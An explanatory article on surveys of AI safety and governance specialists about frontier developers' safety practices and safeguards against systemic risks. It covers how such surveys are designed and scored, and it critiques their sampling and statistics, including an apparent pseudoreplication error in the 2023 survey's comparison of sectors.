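# Surveys of AI safety and governance specialists on practices and priorities

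## What is a survey of AI safety specialists, and how is one made?

A survey of AI safety specialists is a questionnaire for people who work on the safety, security or governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers use these surveys to collect opinions on what the companies building the most capable AI systems should do, which safeguards reduce which risks, and which research or policy goals should be funded first. The six main surveys date from October 2022 to November 2025. Some have a few dozen respondents, and the largest has 272.

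### Who counts as a specialist

A specialist might be an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities, or a lawyer at a think tank who drafts rules for audits. General machine learning researchers are a much larger group, made up of people who publish at the field's main venues, whatever their subject.

AI safety specialists have no licence or register, so each survey team sets its own criteria for who counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit criteria. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI research lab or a policy think tank, or at least three substantive contributions to work on AI governance and risk. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) relied on proxies, mainly a person's publications and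 their position at a relevant organisation. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it had reason to believe knew about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning work that gives great weight to the far future.

The resulting groups differ in professional background. In the 2023 survey, 25 of the 51 respondents worked at an AI developer. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a poll about technical research, 84% of those who described their background named machine learning or computer science, and 7% named public policy or governance. The phrase "expert survey" can also describe a poll of people who don't specialize in AI safety. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) reports the views of 350 foreign policy experts, whom the Council on Foreign Relations, an American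 think tank, asked about AI in 2035.

### Why anyone asks them

AI developers and governments have to choose safety practices before there is data on how well they work. For example, nobody has tracked a large group of similar companies, some with outside audits and some without, to see which caused more disasters. Researchers in environmental health have faced the same difficulty, and they usually respond with expert elicitation, a structured way of consulting experts when knowledge is limited. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes it as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. *We’re only in it for the knowledge?*, from the same field, acknowledges criticism of the method but still ranks it among the best available.

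Schuett and colleagues meant their survey to help best practices emerge, by finding out which practices already had broad support. In their simple model, companies first experiment with different ways of governing themselves, best practices emerge from the experiments, standards bodies write those practices down, and legislators turn the standards into law.

Even when many specialists agree, their survey answers are judgements rather than data on outcomes. Saeri and colleagues concede that their participants may estimate probabilities less accurately than forecasters with a track record, but they chose specialists because distinguishing 24 technical kinds of risk takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

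### From item list to invitation

A survey starts with a list of statements or topics for respondents to rate. Schuett and colleagues drew their 50 statements from what individual developers already did or had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Nearly all the statements begin with "AGI labs should". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The team used "AGI labs" to mean companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are now more often called frontier developers. O'Brien and colleagues started from a published overview of open problems in the safety of large language models, expanded it to 105 research areas in 20 categories, revised it with about 15 experts, and then tested it on a few more.

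A survey cannot measure support for practices it leaves out. At the end of their survey of 50 practices, Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing, and respondents suggested another 50, though some were variations on the originals.

A survey's wording matters as much as its coverage. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) advises pollsters to ask about one concept at a time. One of the 2023 statements was that developers should report accidents and near misses both to state actors and to other developers, so respondents who wanted them to report only to state actors could not answer accurately. The statements also gave no dates, and the team acknowledges that some people may have read "should" as "now" and others as "when AGI is near". Pilot tests catch some problems like these. After six experts thought aloud while using a draft scale of harm, Saeri and colleagues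 raised the lower bound for a "catastrophic" financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

Next, the team chooses its sampling frame, the list of people it will invite. For the 2023 survey, the researchers picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added individuals from elsewhere. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 268 members of the expert network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on AI, plus 111 AI researchers from outside it. (A threshold is a point set in advance, in computing power, capability or risk, at which further action is required.) O'Brien and colleagues drew their frame largely from their item list. They took the papers that exemplified each research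 area and invited each paper's first author. These researchers know their area well but may also have a stake in it, and because the answers were anonymous, the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

Saeri and colleagues recruited more openly. They invited people from a database, let participants nominate colleagues, let people volunteer through a public form, and recruited through professional networks. They could count invitations only for the database and the nominations. Those two methods produced 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited completed the survey.

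The next step is to send invitations, which tend to be more open about the subject in specialist surveys than in polls of the whole field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its large survey of general machine learning researchers explains that the organisers hid the topic in the invitation and paid respondents, so that interest in the subject would have less effect on who replied. By contrast, the 2023 team held a workshop on AGI safety practices for the people it had invited, three days before the survey closed, and reminded attendees to fill in the form. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

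The last survey in the set covered safeguards against systemic risk, which in the European Union's AI Act means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

| Survey | Date | Organisers | Invited | Responded | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance goals (Rethink Priorities) | Oct–Nov 2022 | Rethink Priorities, commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy | 229 | 107 (46.7%) | 53 goals for AI governance |
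| Practices (Schuett and colleagues) | Apr–May 2023 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 92 | 51 (55.4%) | 50 practices for frontier developers |
| Systemic-risk mitigations | Published 2024 | University and think-tank researchers | 303 | 76 (25.1%) | Effectiveness and feasibility of safeguards |
| Thresholds (Schuett and colleagues) | Sept–Oct 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI, University of Oxford | 379 | 166 (43.8%) | 98 statements on thresholds |
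| Technical research (O'Brien and colleagues) | Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with outside researchers | 515 | 53 (10.3%) | 105 research areas |
| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | Sept–Nov 2025 | MIT FutureTech, University of Queensland | No single total | 272 | 24 kinds of AI risk |

O'Brien and colleagues report a response rate of 10.6%, but 53 divided by 515 is 10.3%. "Responded" also means different things in different rows. The 53 respondents in O'Brien and colleagues' survey each rated at least one research area. Of the 166 in the thresholds survey, 116 reached the end, so the opening statements received around 160 answers each and the closing ones about 113. Of the 272 in the Delphi study, 214 finished all three rounds.

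### Why there is no margin of error

Schuett and colleagues describe their sample as purposive, meaning that they chose its members for their expertise rather than at random. This is a sensible way to find people who have thought about questions such as how to keep a dangerous model off the internet, but the results come with no margin of error for experts in general. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and a statistician can use those chances to work out how far the sample's average is likely to differ from the population's. In a purposive sample, nobody knows those chances, and in this field nobody has a complete list of specialists to sample from. Survey researchers use the term coverage error when the sampling frame, the list they sample from, leaves people out. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, calls coverage error a critical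 issue for non-random samples and says it is hard even to define for them.

The 2023 paper nonetheless prints 95% confidence intervals around its averages. In a statement quoted by Langer (2026) in *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollsters' association, AAPOR, calls a margin of sampling error "misleading" when respondents volunteered or selected themselves. AAPOR's own guidance (2016) is less strict. It lists several ways to estimate precision for non-random samples, including resampling and Bayesian models, but all of them depend on assumptions about how the people in the sample relate to everyone else. The 2023 intervals are best read as a measure of how much 51 people's answers vary. They don't account for specialists the team never thought to invite.

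Schuett and colleagues reply in part that the field was small and their 92 invitees made up a large share of its leading figures. If those 92 are the population of interest, simple arithmetic sets limits on their support for a practice. If 50 of the 51 respondents endorsed it and all 41 nonrespondents opposed it, support among the 92 would be 50/92, or 54%. If the nonrespondents all favoured it, support would be 91/92, or 99%. The low figure is implausible, and it is still a majority. The limits are much wider for the technical research survey, where 462 invitees did not respond. Even if all 53 respondents agreed, support among those invited could be as low as 10%.

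### Turning answers into numbers

Most of these surveys use a Likert scale, which the psychologist Rensis Likert described in 1932. Respondents choose from a fixed set of answers running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Both surveys that Jonas Schuett led score the five answers from -2 to 2 and also let respondents say "I don't know". The answers are summarized as the percentage agreeing (the share of people who chose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree") and mean agreement (the average score).

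The headline "80% of experts agree" can describe statements with different levels of support. In an invented example, five respondents rate two statements, with answers scored from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Four strongly agree with statement A and one neither agrees nor disagrees, so 80% agree and the mean is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/5 = 1.6. Four somewhat agree with statement B and one strongly disagrees, so 80% still agree, but the mean is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 - 2)/5 = 0.4.

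The mean can mislead too. If three people strongly agree with a statement C and two strongly disagree, the mean is (6 - 4)/5 = 0.4, the same as for B, even though the group is sharply divided over C. The thresholds team therefore also reports standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are.

Surveyors must also decide how to count "I don't know" answers. The 2023 team included them in its percentages but not in its means. If the neutral respondent on statement A had said "I don't know" instead, the percentage agreeing would have stayed at 80%, but the mean would have risen from 1.6 to 8/4 = 2, the maximum. A high mean on an unfamiliar practice may therefore reflect only the views of people who had heard of it.

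O'Brien and colleagues number the same kind of scale from 1 to 5, so a 4 in their results corresponds to a 1 in the surveys scored from -2 to 2.

### Three kinds of question

The 2023 survey asked respondents whether they agreed with 50 statements about what should be done, such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Respondents did not have to choose between practices such as audits and security, so a person could consistently agree with all 50 statements. They took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey, or about 13 seconds per statement, which is enough time to register an attitude but not to weigh drawbacks. The team did not ask for reasons either, so a "yes" might come from someone who thinks audits prevent disasters or from someone who thinks they are cheap and harmless.

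Some questions ask specialists to predict whether a measure would work. The systemic-risk survey asked how effective and how technically feasible each safeguard was. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether solving a research area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, which they defined as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion. A person can believe that a safeguard works and still oppose it, perhaps because it would shut out independent researchers. Evidence may one day settle whether a safeguard works, but well-informed people may go on disagreeing about whether a company should adopt it, because that depends partly on values.

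The direct way to ask about priorities is a forced choice, in which respondents must pick or rank some options at the expense of others. More often, researchers collect separate ratings and rank the options themselves. O'Brien and colleagues had respondents rate each area's importance, as just described, and its tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They then multiplied the two averages into a promise score with a maximum of 25. An area with 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15 and ranks below one with two 4s, which scores 16. Respondents never compared the areas directly, and since they rated only the areas they knew, the two areas' scores might come from different people. Rethink Priorities instead asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of its 53 goals.

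The Delphi study ranks 24 risks by expected severity. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds, see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the ranking is based on the averages. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which countermeasures would work or how tractable each risk was, so the top-ranked risk is not necessarily the one where additional funding would do the most good.

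## What did the 2023 survey say frontier developers should do?

On average, respondents to the 2023 survey agreed with each of the 50 practices that Schuett and colleagues listed. Mean agreement was 1.39 on the scale from -2 to 2, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed, 4.6% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or said they didn't know. The only practice without majority support was telling other developers before deploying a powerful model.

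Support was strongest for testing models and letting outsiders check them. It was weaker for giving governments and competitors advance notice, and some respondents could not judge practices borrowed from corporate risk management.

### How the team put the survey together

Some of the 50 statements described practices that developers already followed, such as assessing risks before a release, or had announced, such as OpenAI's plan to commission outside audits of its models. A reviewer for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, objected that including these practices could have raised agreement, because about half of the respondents worked at those companies.

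All 51 respondents answered the 30 compulsory statements, and between 36 and 39 answered each of the 20 optional ones. The seven statements with the highest percentage agreeing were all compulsory, and the four with the lowest means were all optional, so the bottom of the ranking reflects the views of fewer people, who had chosen to answer.

The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Twenty-one of the invited experts attended the survey team's workshop on 5 May, so any who responded afterwards had just discussed the subject with the team.

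Schuett and colleagues pre-registered the survey, recording their planned questions and analysis in advance. Doing so makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the striking ones. They list where they departed from the plan. Most importantly, they had planned to study differences by sector and gender using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The sample was too small for this, so they relied on simpler tests that were also in the plan. They also ran a planned search for clusters of respondents with similar answers. The clusters overlapped heavily, so there was no sign of distinct camps, though 51 people may be too few to reveal any.

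### What nearly everyone endorsed

Seven practices each had the agreement of 50 of the 51 respondents (98%). They include dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, and third-party audits, in which an outside body assesses the model. They also include red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

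| Practice | Part of the wording | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | The one other answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | "identify, analyze, and evaluate risks from powerful models" | 47 | 3 | Neutral | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | "assess their models' dangerous capabilities" | 44 | 6 | Don't know | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | "commission third-party model audits" | 43 | 7 | Somewhat disagree | 1.80 |
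| Safety restrictions | "appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models" | 42 | 8 | Neutral | 1.80 |
| Red teaming | "commission external red teams" | 42 | 8 | Strongly disagree | 1.76 |
| Monitoring | "closely monitor deployed systems" | 40 | 10 | Somewhat disagree | 1.75 |
| Review of research before publication | "conduct an internal review to assess potential harms" | 38 | 12 | Strongly disagree | 1.69 |

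The same percentage of respondents agreed with the practice in each row, but some practices drew stronger agreement. Nine more people strongly agreed with assessing a model's risks before deployment than with reviewing research for potential harms before publication.

Several other practices had nearly as much support. Of the 51 respondents, 49 wanted developers to report accidents and near misses, and 49 wanted them to have an emergency plan, which might include switching systems off. Another 49 agreed that "a significant fraction" of employees should work on safety and alignment rather than on making models more capable, and nobody disagreed. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) Of the 39 people who rated the practice, 38 agreed that developers should have a plan for security incidents such as cyberattacks.

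The most demanding of the popular statements was that developers should "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed, 38 of them strongly. However, the statement left out which capabilities would be dangerous enough, how long a pause should last and whether rivals would have to pause too. Schuett and colleagues list as open questions what developers should do after finding a dangerous capability and whether a coordinated pause is feasible. They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement across the whole list.

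### Where support weakened

Notifying other developers before deployment had the lowest mean, 0.44. Of the 38 people who rated it, 16 agreed, 11 were neutral, 6 didn't know and 5 disagreed, so it lacked majority support mainly because people were undecided.

Of the 38 respondents who rated sharing threat intelligence and news of security incidents, 35 were in favour. Respondents may have been more wary of developers sharing news of upcoming releases because that information is more commercially sensitive. Competition law may be another reason, since workshop participants named antitrust as an obstacle to practices that need developers to cooperate.

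Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought advance notice was infeasible. They argue that it may be more feasible than people expect, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they doubt was a coincidence. This is weak evidence, since one company could have learned the other's release date from the press or a customer.

The next lowest mean, 0.64, was for the statement that developers "should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models". Six of the 37 people who rated it disagreed (16.2%), the highest share for any statement in the survey. The proposal to let researchers from rival developers examine a model before deployment had a mean of 0.72, with 23 of 39 people in favour and six against.

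Two practices each drew seven objections from the 51 respondents, though more than 40 supported each. One was that developers should not open-source powerful models (release them for anyone to download and modify) unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. The other was that they should treat a significant update much like a new model and repeat the risk assessment. Most practices on the list drew no more than three objections.

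Support for involving governments depended on the task. Respondents strongly favoured reporting accidents to them and to other developers, but were less supportive of registering large training runs with a state actor (1.06) and notifying one before deployment (0.90). The survey did not name the state actor, and the team speculates that respondents were unsure which one would be appropriate.

Respondents also supported restrictions in general more strongly than particular ways of restricting a model. The statement on "appropriate" safety restrictions had a mean of 1.80, compared with 1.33 for releasing a model in stages, starting with fewer users and applications. The mean was 1.19 for offering a model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to the model without getting a copy, even though that statement asked developers only to "strongly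 consider" doing so. Schuett and colleagues suspect that these statements were too general, because the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances. This explanation is in tension with their view that abstract wording raised agreement elsewhere.

Other statements ranked low partly because many people could not judge them. Of 51 respondents, 13 (25.5%) answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a coordinated system for handling risk across a whole company. Only 57% of all respondents agreed that developers should adopt it, but 76% did when the "I don't know" answers are excluded. The statement gave two published frameworks as examples, and the team suspects that many respondents knew neither. A similarly worded statement about complying with information security standards had seven "I don't know" answers and a much higher mean (1.48 against 1.00). The low rank of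 enterprise risk management is therefore poor evidence that specialists think it useless.

A different group of experts might have rated it with more confidence. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they think their invitations probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggest that future surveys add less senior researchers and people from safety engineering, organisation studies, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

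### Did developers' own employees agree more?

Schuett and colleagues report that mean agreement was 1.54 among people who worked at developers, 1.36 in civil society (think tanks and nonprofit organisations) and 1.16 in academia. They describe the gap between developers and each of the other groups as statistically significant. In their blog summary, *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues write that the experts "closest to the technology" agreed most. That would mean the practices had the most support from the people whose work they would constrain, but the evidence for the claim is weak.

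The team compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U test. In a simple version of this test, each person has one score, and the researcher pairs every developer employee with every academic. U is the number of pairs in which the employee scores higher, with a tie counting as half. With 25 employees and 13 academics there are 325 pairs, so U cannot be more than 325 in this version, but the paper reports a U of 325,295.

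A number that large is possible only if the test treated each rating as coming from a different person. Twenty-five employees who each rate 50 practices produce up to 1,250 ratings, and 13 academics produce up to 650, which makes as many as 812,500 pairs. The reported U for developers against civil society, 1,106,715, is too large even for that method, because civil society also had 13 people. That figure must be wrong or based on different group sizes.

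Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates it with ten rats that take a coordination test on three consecutive days. If a researcher treats the 30 results as coming from 30 animals, the difference between treated and untreated rats has a p-value of 0.045. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The correct analysis, based on ten rats, gives 0.069, which is not significant. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, say the problem artificially inflates the sample size.

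Each person in the 2023 survey rated many practices, and the pooled test treats each rating as independent evidence about that person's whole sector. Someone who readily chooses "strongly agree" will do so for many practices, so a few such people among the 25 employees could make developers look more supportive than academia. Treating related answers as independent can greatly increase false positives. Lazic reports that with ten observations in each of two groups, and a modest correlation of 0.30 within groups, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 37% of the time.

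A sounder method would be to average each person's answers first and then compare 25 averages with 13. Only the team can do this, because it withheld respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity.

The sector averages are also doubtful. The paper reports each sector's mean for all 50 practices, and averaging those means gives 1.42 for developers, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. Academics also had a higher mean than developer employees on 28 of the 50 practices. If each practice is weighted by the number of people who rated it, developers average 1.44, the same as academia and civil society combined. Schuett and colleagues do not explain why their overall figures differ from these. The text lists 13 academics and the tables list 11, but this does not explain the mismatch for developers, because both list 25 developer employees. The survey therefore gives no good reason to think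 that developers' employees agreed more than others.

The answers to individual practices suggest more interesting differences.

| Practice | Developers | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
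| Have an independent internal audit team | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Let rival developers' researchers examine models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Give independent researchers API access | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Developer employees were less keen on a pause than academics and civil society respondents. The published averages imply that all 22 respondents from those two groups in the comparison supported a pause, 20 of them strongly, so the doubts came from developer employees and perhaps from the four respondents outside the comparison. Employees might object because a pause would cost their company money or because they know more about the practical difficulties, but the survey had no question about reasons.

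Company staff were also less supportive than the other groups of notifying governments, but more supportive of publishing risk assessments and opening models to outside researchers. The answers therefore do not suggest that company staff resist scrutiny in general.

Schuett and colleagues tested each practice separately and found no significant difference between sectors on any of them. This doesn't show that the sectors agree, because the groups were so small that a test could easily miss a real difference. Only 18 developer employees and 12 people from the other two groups rated scrutiny by rivals, for example. They also warn that tests on samples of this size may lack sensitivity.

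The gaps also aren't strong evidence of disagreement between the sectors. Three of the 50 gaps between developer employees and everyone else are more than twice their standard error, a measure of how much a result would vary from sample to sample. Chance alone would produce two or three gaps of that size among 50 comparisons. The three gaps, on pausing, notifying a state actor and scrutiny by rivals, are still worth testing in a larger survey.

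### From company practice to law

Dangerous capability evaluations show how the four-step model that Schuett and colleagues proposed is meant to work:

1. **Companies experiment.** Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit organisation, to test it for risky behaviour such as persuasion and long-term planning.
2. **Best practices emerge.** The survey showed that 50 of 51 specialists thought developers should run such evaluations.
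3. **Standards bodies write the practice down.** The Alignment Research Center was already developing a standard for these evaluations, and European standards bodies were working on risk management for the EU's proposed AI Act.
4. **Legislators turn the standard into law.** A law could then require developers to carry out the evaluations.

The team notes that these steps often happen at the same time. In 2023, the EU was drafting its law while companies were still working out how to evaluate their models. The paper therefore addresses all three groups. It encourages developers to compare their practices with the list and fix any gaps, and suggests that regulators use the results to choose which requirements to include. It also recommends that the European standards cover risk assessments before training, dangerous capability evaluations, and pauses when those evaluations find sufficiently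 dangerous capabilities.

The survey fits the model less well for practices that companies had not yet experimented with. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any developer had a chief risk officer, a risk committee on its board or an internal audit team. Specialists still gave all three mean ratings between 1.29 and 1.39. These ratings show that they liked the ideas, but nobody had yet compared different versions inside an AI company to see which worked, and the model's first step is supposed to provide that experience.

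Workshop participants discussed why best practices were slow to emerge. Some obstacles made it hard to decide what good practice was. For example, there were no agreed criteria for judging a model audit, people defined AGI differently, and the field was changing quickly.

Other obstacles would discourage companies from adopting even a practice that everyone agreed on. A developer might accept lower profits for the sake of safety only if its competitors did the same, or might rush ahead for fear that a less responsible company would develop the technology first. Participants also worried that a company's record of the risks it had found could be used against it in a lawsuit, which would give developers a reason not to publish their risk assessments, a practice that 86% of those who rated it supported. The survey could not measure these pressures, since it asked what developers should do and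 not whether they would do it against their own interests.

Some participants suggested a system of outside auditors who would check whether developers followed the agreed practices and could raise concerns more freely than employees. Others wanted binding regulation or more public pressure on the companies.

### What respondents thought was missing

The team published the 50 practices that respondents added, rewritten in the same "AGI labs should" form. Two respondents independently suggested a "merge and assist" clause, in which a lab promises to stop competing with a rival that is closer to building AGI safely and to help it instead. Two suggested an internal review board. Each of the other ideas came from one respondent, so these ideas indicate gaps in the list rather than agreement among respondents.

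Several respondents raised the conflict between profit and public benefit. They wanted developers to adopt governance structures that let them give up profit for society's benefit, to protect themselves against lawsuits for doing so, and to appoint independent directors with a mandate to put society first. The original list of statements covered board committees and audits, but not what a company should do when safety and profit conflict.

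Other suggestions concerned who should decide how much risk is acceptable. One practice on the original list was for developers to publish the level of risk they were willing to take. Some respondents wanted the public and civil society groups to help set that level, for instance through citizens' assemblies. Others wanted developers to report to an international organisation committed to human rights, or to set up ways for affected communities to give feedback.

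Some suggestions would have constrained developers much more than anything the survey asked about. One respondent proposed that companies consider capping the size of their models. Another wanted them to build systems from several smaller models that communicate in English, with logs that investigators could read after an incident. Respondents also called for protecting whistleblowers, evaluating models during training as well as afterwards, and tracking how well models can automate AI research. One wanted precautions in case AI systems turn out to be sentient.

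Schuett and colleagues recommend that later surveys include these suggestions and ask experts to explain their answers. They also want surveys of the public, because they think people beyond the experts they invited should help create best practices.

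## Which safeguards do experts think reduce which risks?

Respondents to the 2023 survey rated what developers should do. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce each of four risks. Reporting safety incidents had the most support, with 70–91% of respondents agreeing that it would reduce a given risk. Risk assessments before deployment (70–86%) and third-party audits (62–87%) were close behind. Many other measures had strong support against some risks and weak support against others.

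Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. All these percentages therefore reflect how well experts think a safeguard could work under good conditions.

### Four risks and 27 measures

Uuk and colleagues took the four risks from the EU's AI Act:

- disruption of critical sectors, for example through cyberattacks on digital infrastructure
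- negative effects on democratic processes, such as elections and public debate
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, together with other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

The questions were about models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the level at which the EU AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk. At the time, these probably included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

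The team collected measures from the literature. In June 2024, 15 people attending a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in California, rated a draft list of 37 measures. The team then dropped some, merged others and added two, leaving 27. It cites the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of these.

The merging makes one result hard to interpret. Ethics reviews and "dual control", a rule that at least two people must approve critical decisions, were among the five lowest-rated measures on the draft list. The final list combines similar measures with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams under the name "risk-focused governance structures". Between 59% and 79% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that these structures would reduce it, and the team made them one of eight priority measures. Respondents could not rate the parts separately,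 so it is unclear whether they supported ethics boards, for example, or only internal auditors.

Even with such bundles, the list covers a small part of what people have proposed. *Preliminary AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025.

Only 29 of the 76 respondents were experts in AI safety. The others worked on AI's connection with discrimination and bias (14), democratic processes (13), CBRN risks (12) or critical infrastructure (8). Respondents rated every measure against every risk, making 108 ratings each, and could explain their reasons. Another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it, and the team discarded their answers.

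The mix of fields brings in people whom a survey of AI safety specialists would miss, but most ratings were on topics outside the rater's own field. For example, the CBRN percentages include all 76 respondents, and the team classed only 12 of them as CBRN experts. Respondents could answer "I don't know", but the paper does not report the CBRN experts' ratings of measures against CBRN risks separately.

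### Imagining a competent regulator

Telling experts to assume good execution makes their ratings easier to compare. Without that instruction, one expert might give audits a low rating because audits cannot find the dangers that matter, and another because companies would hire lenient auditors. The instruction sets aside the second objection, which is about how companies would carry out audits rather than about audits themselves.

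However, it also leaves out how likely companies are to carry out a measure well, which a regulator needs to know. In a hypothetical example, measure A would cut a risk by 40% if companies carried it out well, but there is only a 30% chance that they would. Measure B would cut the risk by 20% if carried out well, and there is a 90% chance of that. If a measure does nothing when carried out badly, A reduces the risk by 12% on average (0.4 × 0.3) and B by 18% (0.2 × 0.9). Respondents who followed the instruction would rate A higher, even though B would reduce the risk more on average.

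The assumption probably also exaggerates the benefits of some measures more than others. For example, the obvious weakness of a company's own risk assessment is that the company has an interest in releasing the model, and a competent regulator would keep that interest in check.

Some respondents struggled to assume, as instructed, that each measure would be executed well. Several wrote that internal assessments before deployment would be biased towards releasing the model, and some feared that assessments before training would turn into "assessment-washing". Raters of the draft list also had to imagine a well-executed version of each measure, but one dismissed ethics reviews by pointing to "recent events at OpenAI". The ratings therefore mix judgements of a measure's potential with pessimism about how companies would apply it, in unknown proportions.

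When asked what else a regulator could require, several respondents suggested fines for non-compliance and making vendors liable for damage. Such penalties would encourage the compliance that respondents were supposed to assume. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that effectiveness depended on significant conditions that might not be met, and that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures.

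### How the ratings change from risk to risk

The table shows the percentage of all 76 respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each risk. The last column gives the percentage who included that measure when they later chose a combination of ten measures.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
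| Risk assessment before deployment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 53 |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
| Outside review of how a company tests its models | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 | 45 |
| Advanced model access for vetted researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| Basic access for vetted researchers | 71 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 36 |
| Whistleblower protections | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 54 |
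| Intolerable-risk thresholds | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 | 45 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 | 42 |
| Capability restrictions | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 | 41 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Unlearning techniques | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 | 9 |

Experts rated capability restrictions differently depending on the risk. These restrictions limit what a deployed model can do, for example by stopping it from browsing the web or carrying out long tasks on its own. Of the 76 respondents, 57 agreed that the restrictions would reduce CBRN risks and 55 that they would protect critical sectors. Only 37 thought the restrictions would help democracy. On whether they would reduce bias, 25 agreed, 22 were neutral and 17 disagreed.

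This pattern makes sense because a model that cannot use tools or act for long without supervision is less able to carry out a cyberattack, but it can still give a biased assessment of a job applicant in a single reply. By contrast, 36 people strongly agreed that careful selection of training data would reduce bias, more than for any other measure, but only 31 agreed even somewhat that it would protect democratic processes.

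Across all 27 measures, average agreement was 70% for CBRN risks, 65% for critical sectors, 57% for bias and 52% for democracy. One reason may be how quickly the risks develop. In written comments, respondents said safety drills suited sudden emergencies better than gradual problems such as bias or damage to democracy, and that audits might miss risks that evolve slowly. Most of the measures apply to one company and one model, often at one moment before release, while harm to public debate may build up over years and across many products.

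Experts agreed more consistently across the four risks about measures that let outsiders examine a model. Agreement on whistleblower protections ranged only from 66% to 75%, while agreement on intolerable-risk thresholds ranged from 51% to 78%. These thresholds are red lines, set by a third party such as a regulator, at which a company must immediately halt development or deployment. Agreement on them was much lower for democracy, perhaps because such a line is easier to picture for help with a biological weapon than for an effect on elections.

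Some respondents also said their answers would have been more precise if the survey had matched measures to specific scenarios, such as a government using AI to develop a new pathogen or a small group retraining a model for malicious purposes. A filter on a company's own service might stop an amateur but do little against a state with its own models.

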